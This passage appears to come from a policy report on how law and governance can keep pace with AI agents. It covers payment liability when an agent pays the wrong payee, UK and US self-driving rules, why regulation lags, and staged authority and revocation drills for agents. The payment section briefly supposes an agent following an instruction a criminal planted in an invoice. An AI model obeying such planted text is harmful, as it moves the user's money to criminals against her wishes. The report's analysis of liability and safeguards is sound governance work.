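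A customer's carelessness doesn't raise these limits. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which now administers the rules as Regulation E, says that a customer who writes her PIN on her card keeps the same protection.

The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) credits the act with giving consumers the confidence to move from cash and cheques to electronic payment. The praise is notable because the association's members have to pay for the protection, but nobody can know how quickly people would have switched without the act.

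The commission deserves only part of the credit. It made 19 recommendations on privacy, and the Office of Technology Assessment found that Congress had enacted only a few of them by 1982. Vidan argues that the commission assumed electronic payment was inevitable and discounted the views of people who didn't want it. In November 1976, after a news story gave the commission's address, more than 6,000 people wrote to it in about a week, and its staff were surprised by the public's interest.

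### When an agent pays the wrong plumber

Suppose a customer in Ohio gives an AI agent her bank login and asks it to pay $900 to Miller Plumbing, which has just repaired her boiler. The agent instead pays a different Miller Plumbing in another state. That firm has closed, and she can't get the money back. Does the $50 cap protect her?

The cap applies only to an unauthorised transfer. Under CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, this means a transfer that a "person" other than the consumer starts without actual authority, and from which the consumer gets no benefit. She got no benefit here, but the regulation defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and an AI agent is neither.

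A court could treat the agent as the consumer's tool, which would mean that she made the payment herself and it was authorised. Or it could decide that the agent's vendor made the payment, since the vendor is an organisation. That wouldn't help her either, because the definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer has "furnished" a means of access, such as a card or code. In the official commentary's example, a family member or co-worker exceeds the authority the consumer gave, and she is fully liable unless she has already told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers.

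Either way, she probably loses the whole $900. Small changes to the story produce very different results:

| What happens to the $900 | Does the law limit her loss? | Her likely loss |
|---|---|---|
| A thief takes her card and she reports it the next day | Yes | $50 |
| A fraudster with a fake agent tricks her into revealing her login, and she reports it promptly | Yes | $50 at most |
| Her real agent pays the wrong plumber | Probably not | $900 |
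| Her real agent makes the payment after she has told the bank to stop accepting its transfers | Probably | Nothing |
| A criminal plants an instruction in an invoice, and her real agent follows it | Unclear | Between nothing and $900 |

The fake agent is different because the CFPB does not regard a consumer as having furnished access if someone obtained it by fraud (*Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*). The planted instruction is harder to classify because the criminal never held the consumer's login. She willingly gave it to a genuine agent, which then followed the criminal's instruction.

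The furnished-access rule gives customers a useful way to revoke an agent's authority. Once a customer has told the bank to stop accepting the agent's transfers, she should not bear later losses, even if the vendor still has her login. But if the agent logs in as the customer, the bank may be unable to tell its payments from hers. Exercising the legal right to revoke then depends on agents having separate identities, which engineers are still standardising.

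She would have been better off with a credit card. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) notes that card law also treats many payments by an agent as authorised, but it lets consumers dispute purchases they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. She could argue that the second plumber never did any work for her.

The Center for Data Innovation's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) recommends that the CFPB update Regulation E to cover agents that order the wrong item or accept an obviously mistaken price. The Consumer Bankers Association considers immediate changes unlikely and perhaps unnecessary, and suggests that payment networks could write their own rules instead. By November 2026 the CFPB had issued no rule on AI agents under Regulation E, according to Chargeflow (2026), which sells tools for payment disputes.

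The furnished-access rule is reasonable because a bank can't know that a customer told her nephew to spend only $100, and if it had to refund every purchase she regretted, some people would lie. This reason is weaker when the bank can see the limit. If the customer had signed a mandate naming the right plumber's account, and the bank had received it with the payment request, the bank could have blocked the transfer, so it would make sense for the bank to bear the loss. The 1978 rule doesn't provide for this case because a bank card carried no instructions from its owner about whom to pay.

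The same distinction between authorised and unauthorised payments had already caused trouble with instant payment apps, where criminals persuade people to send the money themselves. *Statement for the Record* (Rust, 2026) reports that in December 2024 the CFPB sued the company behind the Zelle network and three large banks over an estimated $870 million in consumer losses. The bureau dropped the case the following March. But the act still worked for unauthorised payments, the kind of loss Congress had in mind. Rust also reports that in January 2025 the bureau ordered the owner of Cash App, another payment app, to pay $175 million, partly for failing to investigate unauthorised transactions properly.

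The Electronic Fund Transfer Act's liability cap was usable before most Americans had used a cash machine, and its broad definition of an access device let it cover later technologies. The Act fits theft much better than delegation. The commission and Congress took a total of four years to produce it. If a commission on AI had begun work when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, a law would arrive in December 2026 on the same timetable.

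### Automated driving in Britain and the United States

An automated vehicle is an unusually dangerous kind of delegate, and Britain and the United States chose very different times to regulate it.

| Date | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| September 2014 | | California starts requiring permits for tests on public roads |
| December 2016 | | Uber refuses to get a permit and moves its test cars to Arizona |
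| March 2018 | The government announces a legal review | An Uber test car kills a pedestrian in Arizona |
| June 2021 | | The federal road safety agency orders companies to report crashes |
| January 2022 | The review ends with 75 recommendations | |
| October 2023 | | A Cruise robotaxi drags a pedestrian in San Francisco |
| May 2024 | The Automated Vehicles Act becomes law | |
| June 2025 | The government plans pilots from spring 2026 and the full system for the second half of 2027 | The federal agency relaxes its reporting order |

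The British government asked the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, two independent bodies that recommend legal reforms, to work out who should be responsible for a self-driving vehicle. The commissions consulted the public three times over about three years. Their main proposal was to assign each of a driver's legal duties to somebody.

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually its manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how the vehicle drives. While the system is driving, the person in the driving seat can't be prosecuted for offences such as speeding, but is still responsible for matters such as insurance and must take over if the vehicle gives enough warning. If nobody on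 board has that role, as in a robotaxi, a licensed operator must oversee the journey.

The act also makes it a crime for a responsible company to withhold safety information from the regulator or give it false information. The manager the company has named to supply that information can be prosecuted too. The government can fine the company or withdraw its authorisation.

In the United States, federal policy on automated driving before 2018 was mainly voluntary guidance. The House passed a bill in September 2017, but the Senate never voted on it. States made their own rules, and Arizona's governor had invited companies to test there with few conditions.

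On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her, and that its designers had not allowed for pedestrians outside designated crossings. Uber had also switched off the car's original emergency braking during automated driving, to avoid conflicts with its own software. The employee responsible for monitoring the drive was watching a television programme on her phone instead of the road. Investigators named her inattention as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber's poor safety management and Arizona's weak oversight.

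The employee pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, while Uber faced no criminal charge. Britain's act would not have clearly settled this case either, because she was a test driver whose job was to supervise an unfinished system.

The federal crash-reporting order came 39 months after Herzberg's death, and crashes involving driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's had added to the pressure for it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) used powers it already had, so it could have acted much sooner. Companies had to report the most serious crashes within one day and send an update after ten days.

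A crash involving Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, soon tested the order. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which also hit her. The Cruise vehicle stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. California's motor vehicle department said Cruise had not shown it the video of the dragging, and that it learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise said it had played the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise concluded that staff had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection and had failed to mention the dragging aloud.

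The reporting order relied on the company's own account, so Cruise could easily weaken it by leaving facts out. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million civil penalty to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report, small amounts for a company on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion. California had the stronger power to suspend Cruise's driverless permits, and it did so 22 days after the crash, which took the company's robotaxis off the state's roads. General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024.

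By the end of 2025, Congress had still not passed a general law on automated driving. The relaxed federal order gives companies five days to report serious crashes. Robotaxis have spread anyway. By then, Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, was carrying paying passengers without a driver in several US cities. In its own studies, its cars had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. If those results hold, a country that waits for complete rules will also have some deaths that the technology could have prevented.

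Britain's act was published in time, but it was not usable when it passed because the government still had to write the safety standard and the detailed regulations. The government therefore planned an earlier permit scheme for pilot projects. Waymo said in October 2025 that it aimed to carry passengers in London in 2026, the year before the full system was due. The act should fit the vehicles that arrive, because it assigns responsibility without prescribing how the software should work, but nobody will know whether it does until it is applied to a serious crash.

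### What made early rules possible

These cases disprove the claim that rules always follow failure, but they don't show that lawmakers can regulate a technology nobody has seen. UETA's drafters could watch computers order car parts, and Congress could watch the first cash machines. Britain announced its review shortly before the Uber crash, but the Law Commissions could then learn from years of American experience.

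Each group of lawmakers also had a simple model of what the machine was doing: a program sends an order on someone's behalf, a card takes money from an account, and a vehicle does the work of a driver. These models let them decide who was responsible without predicting the technology. Their rules worked best on questions of responsibility and worst in cases the model didn't cover, such as when an agent has permission to pay but chooses the wrong payee.

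Among current proposals in Congress for AI agents, Senate bill S. 5051 would have NIST identify open protocols for limited, verifiable and revocable delegation, or develop standards where none exist. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) lists liability for an agent's mistaken or unauthorised actions among the open questions. Its example is a user who asks an agent for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive booking than she expected. Better protocols would help show what she had authorised, but someone would still have to decide who pays for the room.

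A standing body with time to work on the problem also helped. UETA took about two years to draft, and the Law Commissions' review took almost four. But creating such a body does not guarantee a good law. The payments commission wasted its first year, and much of its advice was ignored.

The industry's need for permission or legal certainty probably mattered most. Online sellers wanted courts to enforce their contracts, and companies that wanted to run driverless cars in Britain faced laws that assumed every car had a driver, so both industries stood to gain from new legislation. Banks needed a law less, and many opposed Proxmire's moratorium, but they needed customers to trust the machines.

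Most companies that sell AI agents need no permission to start. A vendor can release a purchasing agent today, and UETA already makes its orders binding in 49 states. The main exceptions are businesses such as UK financial firms, which need a licence for some of what their agents do.

A permit requirement also works only where a company can't easily avoid it. When California insisted on a permit in December 2016, Uber loaded its test cars onto trucks and sent them to Arizona. A company that sells software agents could move more easily because it would have no cars to transport.

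## Why do rules tend to arrive late, and must they?

A rule can be late because nobody understood the technology in time, because legislatures and agencies work slowly, or because it took a disaster to get a finished draft adopted. These causes have different remedies, so it matters which of them apply to AI agents.

### Easy to change or well understood, but rarely both

The best-known explanation is the "dilemma of control", which David Collingridge described in *The social control of technology* (1980). While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody can predict its effects on society. Once the effects are clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. For example, a vendor with 20 customers can quickly redesign its ordering agent if it learns that the agent sometimes doubles orders. If 20,000 shops have connected the agent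 to their tills and warehouses, the same redesign could break thousands of working systems.

Collingridge preferred decisions that people could easily correct if they turned out badly, and he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. A shop that gives its agent authority for only 30 days, and can cancel it sooner, follows his advice on a small scale.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* compares the dilemma with several decades of environmental and safety regulation, and finds it real but less of an obstacle than it sounds. Collingridge thought nuclear power was the clearest case. Yet the United States has had only one large-scale failure of a commercial reactor, at Three Mile Island in 1979, and the projected number of deaths from the radiation is zero. Regulators could not calculate a reactor's risks precisely, but they were well placed to control them because there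 were few sites, technically competent organisations ran them, and almost everyone agreed that strict precautions were necessary.

A new technology can also cause familiar harms. A new engine may emit the same pollutants as an old one, and regulators know how to measure them. Most of the successes in *Social Control of Technological Risks* involve harms of this kind. Even then, the rules often came after millions of dirty cars were on the road. The rules caught up later, which is good enough only if the damage in the meantime is reversible.

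Regulation was slower and more contentious when scientists discovered a new way for something to cause harm, such as the effect of refrigerant gases on the ozone layer. It was also harder when the harm depended on how people changed their behaviour, as with smartphones and driving, or when one name covered many different technologies. *Social Control of Technological Risks* lists artificial intelligence as an example of the last problem.

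Some risks from AI agents are familiar. Anyone who has employed a buying clerk would recognise the loss when an agent spends £800 against a limit of £500, so ignorance is a poor excuse for having no rule on spending limits. Ignorance is a better excuse for lacking rules on less familiar risks, such as agents at several companies reacting to one another's orders.

### Is the law too slow?

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, describes a "pacing problem" in which "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation" (interview in ASU News, *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends*, 2018). In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), he blames gridlocked legislatures, ossified regulation and slow courts. As a result, some technologies fall under outdated rules and others have no meaningful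 oversight.

The history of trading rules supports him up to a point. The CFTC began consulting on automated trading in 2013 and took seven years to adopt three short principles. But Rich Authorization Requests, the standard for exact permissions, didn't need a vote in any parliament and still took about four years. Getting many organisations to agree on a text is slow, whether or not it is a law.

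Some of the delay is deliberate. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Pacing Problem Unplugged, Part 1* points out that regulators who write rules too soon may waste effort on an innovation that doesn't last, or make the rules too strict or too loose. US banking regulators gave a similar reason for leaving agentic AI out of their model-risk guidance. Waiting is sensible if it brings useful information, but regulators don't need more years of data to decide that a spending limit offered to a customer should work.

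Lyria Bennett Moses, a law professor at the University of New South Wales, thinks it is too crude to say that law lags behind technology. She distinguishes four problems: a new technology may need a rule that doesn't exist, courts may be unsure how an existing rule applies, a rule may cover too much or too little, or a rule may be obsolete.

AI agents provide clear examples of the first three. No English statute requires vendors to enforce spending limits outside the model. US payment law doesn't make clear who bears the loss when an agent follows a criminal's planted instruction. The EU AI Act's high-risk list leaves out agents that order stock. One court ruling could resolve the uncertainty about payments, but the other two problems probably need new legislation. In some areas, such as those the UK's Consumer Duty covers, the law isn't late.

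Marchant's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* recommends soft law for AI, meaning guidance, codes and standards without direct legal force. Marchant concedes that soft law is far from perfect. Governments can publish such guidance without waiting for a legislature, as Singapore did in January 2026, but it offers suppliers and customers little help when a firm ignores it.

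### Do disasters create laws or release drafts?

Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin note in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) that scholars of regulation commonly say new laws follow crises, tragedies or scandals. *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (Balleisen, 2014), for example, links nineteenth-century mining accidents to workplace safety rules, and railway accidents to mandatory safety equipment.

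Carpenter and Sin studied the US drug law of 1938. In September and October 1937, more than 100 Americans died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine dissolved in a poison normally used as antifreeze. The manufacturer had not tested the mixture for toxicity, and no law required it to. Ballentine (1981) explains in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the product only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it didn't. In June 1938, about eight months after the deaths, the new law gave the FDA power to check that drugs were safe before they went on sale.

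But the bill had already spent five years in Congress, according to FDA's *Part II*. Ballentine adds that Congress had resolved most of the disagreements by 1937, though the bill was stalled. In her account, the deaths sped up the law's passage and led Congress to add the section on new drugs.

Carpenter's 2010 history of the FDA gives the agency more of the credit. According to Asterisk's *Reputation (FDA's Version)*, he argues that the FDA had sought the power to approve drugs for some time before the deaths. The disaster received limited news coverage until a government report drew attention to the death of one young girl. Ballentine's and Carpenter's accounts are compatible, since the FDA already wanted this power and the deaths helped it add the power to a nearly finished bill.

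The next major US drug law passed without a large disaster in the United States. In 1962 a reform bill that the FDA had helped draft was struggling in Congress. Staff of a Senate subcommittee then leaked a story to *The Washington Post* about Frances Kelsey, an FDA officer who had refused to approve thalidomide, a drug that had caused severe birth defects in other countries. The *Post* published the story in July, and Congress passed the law by October.

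Political scientists call this kind of trigger a focusing event. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) uses Thomas Birkland's definition, which requires the event to be sudden and fairly rare, to cause harm or reveal possible harm, and to affect a particular place or group. Officials and the public must also learn about it at almost the same time.

In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) found from natural disasters and industrial accidents that most focusing events change which issues dominate debate in a field. Changing the law is harder, though it does happen. The Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a long deadlock and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, but US school shootings attract enormous attention and do not often lead to new policy. DeLeo and colleagues cite evidence that a single event rarely creates an opportunity for change, and that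 such opportunities more often come from accumulated experience.

The events that trigger new rules are also hard to predict. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) covers US financial laws from 1913 to 2020 and finds that financial crises, close elections, a large bank merger and a pandemic all set off major legislative efforts. People who want a new rule can draft it in advance, but they can't plan the event that gets it passed.

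The drug laws and the market access rule, which the SEC proposed before the flash crash, suggest that disasters more often speed up and reshape existing drafts than create laws from nothing. But researchers who start with disasters will miss rules that passed quietly. No catastrophe prompted UETA, the US model law on electronic contracts. In the 1970s, biologists paused early experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, then resumed them under tighter laboratory rules after assessing the risks. The catastrophe they feared never happened, and we can't tell whether the precautions prevented an accident or the danger was small to begin with. That uncertainty is one reason successful preparation gets less attention.

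### Are laws written in a crisis any good?

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, thinks many rules made after a crisis are bad. *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (Romano, 2005) examines the law that Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. Reformers had been promoting several of its main provisions for years, and Romano argues that these had little to do with why Enron failed. Research available at the time suggested that the provisions wouldn't work, but Congress overlooked or ignored it.

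The law was also expensive, especially for small companies. In one survey, companies with revenue under $25 million expected to spend an average of $222,200 on outside help to comply with the law's rules on internal controls. That is at least 0.9 per cent of their revenue, compared with at most 0.06 per cent for companies with revenue above $5 billion. Only ten small companies responded, so the exact figures are unreliable.

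Sarbanes-Oxley also required executives to certify their companies' financial statements. The SEC later required brokers' chief executives to make a similar certification, but this did not help at Knight Capital.

In a later paper, *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, Romano describes an "Iron Law" of financial regulation. She argues that legislators under pressure to act choose ready-made solutions and leave the details to agencies, and that repeated crises add rules that are hard to remove. A law passed quickly can also take a long time to have any effect. The Regulatory Review's *Dodd-Frank's Regulatory Morass* notes that agencies went long past the deadlines for some of the detailed rules that Congress ordered after the 2008 financial crisis.

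Romano proposes giving crisis laws an expiry date so that Congress has to review them once it knows more, as The Regulatory Review's *Improving Crisis-driven Financial Regulation* (2013) explains. John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, worries more about getting no reform at all. In *The political economy of Dodd-Frank*, he argues that only a catastrophic market collapse lets financial reformers overcome resistance. If he is right, an expiry date could help opponents of a good law, who could let it lapse once the public lost interest.

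Romano's evidence is a good reason to distrust solutions that reformers attach to whatever crisis occurs. It is a weaker argument against acting after a crisis, because how good the new rules are depends partly on the drafts already available. The 1938 drug law came from a bill that Congress had debated for years, and regulators had opened the market access rule to public comment before the flash crash.

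### How much does use grow during a delay?

A delay matters more when use is growing quickly. Suppose the number of orders that AI agents place doubles every D months, and a tool for limiting those orders takes L months to prepare. In the meantime, the number of orders per day grows by a factor of

2^(L/D)

If daily orders double every six months and the tool takes 24 months to build, agents that placed 10,000 orders a day when work began will place 160,000 a day when the tool is ready. If growth had always been this fast, fifteen-sixteenths of all the orders agents had ever placed by then would have been placed during those 24 months. If the tool were finished six months earlier, agents would be placing half as many orders a day when it was ready, or 80,000.

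The real doubling time is unknown. According to McKinsey's survey, the share of large organisations scaling agents rose from 27 to 40 per cent in a year, which would mean a doubling time of about 21 months. But this counts organisations rather than orders, and each organisation could be giving its agents much more work. Here is how much use would grow at three possible doubling times, with delays taken from earlier cases:

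| Delay | Doubling every 6 months | Every 12 months | Every 21 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market access rule, proposal to full force: 22 months | 13 times | 3.6 times | 2.1 times |
| UETA, drafting only: about 24 months | 16 times | 4 times | 2.2 times |
| Rich Authorization Requests, first draft to standard: about 48 months | 256 times | 16 times | 4.9 times |

Growth would probably slow long before it reached the 256-fold figure. But with a six-month doubling time, most agents would already be installed before even a fairly prompt rule arrived. This makes Collingridge's dilemma worse, because vendors and customers would have to change all those systems.

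A tool that covers only the riskiest uses may be ready sooner. Suppose that 1 in 100 orders is large enough to cause serious losses, so agents place 100 such orders a day at the start. If that number doubled every six months, about 395,000 large orders would go through before a general tool arrived after 24 months. If a simpler tool for large orders took six months, only about 26,000 would go through first, or one-fifteenth as many. The advantage would be greater if large orders grew faster than the rest. If they doubled every four months, about 34 times as many would go through before the general tool arrived as before the simpler one did.

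Such a tool would not cover the other 99 per cent of orders, and agents could evade it by splitting large orders unless it also counted totals.

Stock exchanges used this approach after the flash crash. Regulators approved simple trading pauses for the largest stocks within 35 days, but the more sophisticated price bands did not arrive until 2013, 35 months after the crash. Investors were much better off with the crude pauses than they would have been with nothing in the meantime.

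### The trading, aviation, payment and driving cases compared

The table below gives dates for the cases in earlier sections. The first warning in each case is the earliest clear sign that the authorities or the industry had reason to worry. Choosing that date involves some judgement.

| Case | First use | First warning | Major failure | Rule published | Rule required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated trading through US brokers | By 2003 | By December 2005 | May 2010; August 2012 | November 2010 | July to November 2011 |
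| Delegated US aircraft certification | 2005, for the current programme | November 2011 | October 2018; March 2019 | December 2020 | From December 2020, in stages |
| US electronic payments | By 1974 | October 1974 | None before the law | 1978 | February 1979, for loss limits |
| Automated driving, US crash reporting | Road tests by 2014 | By September 2014 | March 2018 | June 2021 | June 2021; relaxed June 2025 |
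| Automated driving, Britain | No commercial service before the law | March 2018 | None in Britain before the law | May 2024 | Planned for the second half of 2027 |

Mandatory rules came about four years after the first warning in payments, six in trading, almost seven in US automated driving and nine in aviation. Britain's rules for automated driving will have taken more than nine years if the government keeps to its plan. Britain's lawmakers were among the slowest, but they look early because they started before companies were carrying passengers without drivers on British roads, and those companies needed the law to change first.

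Having a rule in force doesn't guarantee protection, as Knight Capital's 2012 loss showed. When a rule follows a disaster, the disaster may not have caused it. Congress changed aircraft certification after the 737 MAX crashes, but the inspector general had been criticising the FAA's oversight for years.

Five cases are too few to show how often rules arrive early. Rules were early in two of them, if we count payments and British driving. Even if the five were a random sample of all regulated technologies, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 85 per cent. The sample isn't random, because most of the cases are well documented only because people died, lost money or argued in public, and two concern the same technology.

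The dates can also mislead, because the length of the delay depends on which law is counted as the end of it. Shreves claims in *When Will AI Agents Get Their Wagner Act?* that new kinds of economic actor typically wait about half a century for proper governance, and that AI agents may be following the same path. One example is American labour unions, which formed a national federation in 1886 and got a federal collective bargaining law in 1935. Another is the industrial corporation, for which Shreves lists major US laws from 1890, 1914 and 1934. Counting to the first of these laws instead of the last shortens the wait by 44 years. Electronic payments are a clear counterexample, since they had a liability cap within about a decade of the first US cash machines.

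### Which causes apply to AI agents?

Slow procedures and deliberate waiting are clearly reasons why rules for AI agents arrive late. Lack of knowledge is less of a reason, at least for limits on money, suppliers and time, because OpenAI's researchers had publicly described most of the necessary controls by December 2023. The warnings about MCAS, by contrast, mostly stayed inside Boeing. But public warnings don't guarantee action, as the inspector general found with the FAA.

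Late corrections should be easier for software than for aircraft. The 737 MAX was grounded for 20 months, while a vendor can often update every customer's ordering agent overnight. This advantage disappears when many companies have to change their systems together. If suppliers' software can't read the limits in a shop's token, an update from the shop's vendor won't fix the problem. Habits, such as giving agents passwords, are also hard to change.

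AI agents differ most from the earlier cases in how fast their use may grow and how fast they act. In *Delegation Without Living Governance*, Rohde (2026) argues that rules written in advance and accountability after the fact both fail when software makes thousands of decisions faster than people can review them. He wants continuous oversight while the system runs. His argument is conceptual and offers no new data, but the problem is real for decisions that depend on judgement, such as whether a shop needs more umbrellas in a dry June.

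He goes too far in dismissing rules written in advance. Fast agents need fast checks, but people can take their time writing many of the rules that those checks enforce. A payment system can enforce a £500 limit in milliseconds, even if the owner set it months ago. The market access rule works the same way, so the SEC did not have to predict what trading programs would do in 2026.

A focusing event may not help much with the agents that shops and offices use. Small losses scattered across many shops don't look like a disaster, and each owner may think the mistake was unique. The Medicare breach was more dramatic, and the Australian government announced plans for an AI safety regulator 48 days after the Prime Minister disclosed it. But the regulator's standards are for frontier AI companies, so they could prevent another breach like OpenAI's without doing anything about a vendor whose spending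 limit doesn't work.

DeLeo and colleagues explain that lawmakers usually learn about slow-building problems, such as emerging diseases, through indicators, which are statistics that show a problem getting worse. If these mount quickly enough, they can have much the same effect as a sudden disaster. Health agencies can count cases of influenza because doctors and laboratories report them. Nobody has a comparable count of mistaken orders by AI agents, partly because vendors don't have to report them.

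## What would it take for governance to catch up with AI agents?

Many firms can't list the AI agents they are running. Chatterjee (2026), in *The Agentic Governance Gap*, calls this the second most common failure in governing agents. The most common is letting separate teams deploy agents while nobody tracks the total risk. Chatterjee considers emergency stops that "have never been exercised under realistic conditions" the hardest failure to fix. The essay gives no survey data, but a firm can't limit or stop an agent it doesn't know about, so it has to start by listing its agents.

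The table below shows the steps needed to get from that list to a rule that an agent must have proven controls before it gets more power. The times are rough estimates based on how long similar work has taken in other fields.

| Step | Who could act first | Time needed | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the agents in use | Deploying firms, with data from cloud providers | 1 to 3 months | Staff connect agents without telling anyone |
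| Give each agent an identity and a named owner | Deploying firms | 3 to 6 months | Agents already running on shared accounts |
| Agree on a few protocols | Standards bodies and large buyers | 1 to 4 years | Rival proposals |
| Build free reference versions | NIST, vendors and open-source projects | 6 to 12 months after a stable draft | Nobody earns money by maintaining them |
| Test revocation | Deploying firms, then their suppliers | Days within a firm; between firms, once reference versions exist | Tests interrupt real work |
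| Report incidents | Vendors and trade bodies, then regulators | 6 months if voluntary; 2 years or more by law | Fear of lawsuits and bad publicity |
| Require proven controls for greater authority | Payment networks, insurers, supervisors and public buyers | 1 to 2 years after the tools are usable | Competitors that ask for less |

A firm doesn't need anyone else's agreement to list its agents, assign owners and check that it can stop them, so a determined firm could finish in under a year. Protocols take longest, but only dealings between firms depend on them. Incident reporting can also start early, because a shop can report a doubled order before engineers have settled how agents should identify themselves.

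Agents already in use complicate the early work. If an agent runs on a shared account, closing the account may break a dozen other programs. The firm can instead give the agent its own identity with narrow permissions, see which of its requests fail over a month, and then remove its access to the old account. Expiry dates make such changes easier. Our shop's agent holds its authority for 30 days, so any new condition can apply at the next renewal. An agent with a permanent password has no renewal date, so a firm should look for such agents first.

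Large buyers could shorten the work on protocols. A group of retailers and suppliers could agree on 20 fields for a stock order, such as the supplier, the maximum price and the end date, and send them using existing extensions to OAuth. That might take a year, whereas a new protocol could take four. But large vendors, which can send the most people to meetings, might choose a format that suits their own products. The IETF requires at least two independent implementations that work together before it gives a specification its highest status. A buyers' group could copy this test and insist that a small vendor write one of the two.

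Chatterjee wants firms to hold drills that measure how long it takes to stop an agent. Suppose the shop's owner revokes the packaging agent's authority at 11:00 on a busy Tuesday, while one supplier's server is offline, and the last order goes through at 11:20. If she can afford to lose £500, she should limit the agent's spending to

£500 ÷ 20 minutes = £25 a minute

until she can stop it faster. A drill on a quiet Sunday would probably give a shorter time and a limit that is too high.

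Aviation has a model for incident reporting that doesn't depend on punishment. Since 1976, US pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which removes their names. The FAA generally doesn't penalise an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. A trade body could set up a similar scheme for AI agents within months, but firms wouldn't trust it until regulators promised the same kind of leniency.

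### How much evidence should an agent need?

A bank that raises its refund agent's limit from £50 to £250 and then to £1,000 is already giving the agent authority in stages, but it usually has no rule for how much evidence each increase requires.

Statistics can supply a simple one. If an agent has made n refunds without an error, and errors are independent, the bank can be about 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below 3/n. After 500 correct refunds, the rate could still be as high as 0.6 per cent. If each error loses the whole refund, the expected loss is at most 30p per refund at a £50 limit but £6 at £1,000. To keep the expected loss below c when the limit is L, the bank needs

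n ≥ 3L/c

correct refunds. With c at 30p, that means 500 refunds for a £50 limit, 2,500 for £250 and 10,000 for £1,000.

The refunds have to be the right size, but the agent can build up that record by proposing large refunds while an employee decides each one. At 40 a day, 10,000 refunds would take 250 working days, or about a year. If the bank accepted an expected loss of £3 per refund, it would need only 1,000, which would take five weeks.

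The employee's approval is weak evidence if she has stopped reading the proposals. The bank can check whether she is reading them by slipping in some refunds it knows are wrong and counting how many she catches.

A change of model is harder to deal with. AI developers now release new models so often that the bank may never have a full year's record for any one of them. It could keep its 10,000 past cases, run the new model on them overnight, and then require a shorter live trial. The bank would still need the trial because old cases won't contain new kinds of fraud.

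It should be possible to reduce an agent's authority as well as extend it. For example, two bad refunds in a week could automatically return the agent's refund limit to £50, without a meeting to debate the change. Chatterjee also wants a tested way to halt the agent to be in place before it gets broader powers.

Consumers can't gather this much evidence themselves. The FCA's guidance for consumers describes approving each transaction or letting an agent work within preset limits, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026). A cautious customer might start with approvals and move to limits later. But if she makes 60 purchases a year through an agent, she will need more than eight years to reach 500. Her vendor could pool the records of thousands of customers in a day, but she would depend on it to report the errors honestly.

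### Testing alongside the regulator

The FCA runs a service called AI Live Testing for firms that are ready to use an AI system in the market. It planned two groups of about five to ten firms each, with the first starting in October 2025 (FCA (2025)). The FCA and a technical partner, Advai, help each firm work out how to manage the system's risks and monitor it once it is live.

Seven firms joined the first group, including NatWest, Monzo and Santander, and eight joined the second, including Barclays and UBS, according to the FCA (2026). Scottish Widows is in both, so there are 14 firms in total. The second group began testing in April 2026, on uses that include payments by AI agents, detecting money laundering and explaining credit scores to consumers.

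The main publication so far is the FCA's collection of good and poor practice, released on 19 October 2026 and based partly on the testing. The examples cover accountability, operational resilience and the treatment of customers, according to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). Firms liked the FCA's decision not to write AI-specific rules but had found it hard to apply the existing ones to new situations. A parliamentary committee had also asked for practical guidance by the end of the year.

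We can't yet judge whether the testing made any system safer, because the FCA won't publish its evaluation until the first quarter of 2027. Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reported that the FCA's Jessica Rusu expected consumer applications to reach the market "in earnest" about a year before the evaluation is due. So regulator-run testing hasn't got ahead of production either. But going from the first call for applications to published guidance took only 15 months, much faster than most legislation.

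It also covers very few firms. The FCA regulates tens of thousands, and the ones that volunteer are probably more careful than average. Other firms have to learn the lessons through guidance, and LawFuel expects supervisors to examine how firms use AI more closely. Vendors that don't need a licence have no supervisor to learn from. The FCA planned to review the limits of what it regulates within three to six months of the Mills Review, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026), so that work should finish by about January 2027.

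Some risks won't appear when firms test agents one at a time. Suchitra Nair of Deloitte told Reuters that many agents might react to the same market signal, move deposits at once and speed up a bank run. Each agent could pass its own test, since its customer wanted savings moved to a better account. To find this problem, the FCA would have to run agents from several banks in one simulation and expose them all to the same bad news.

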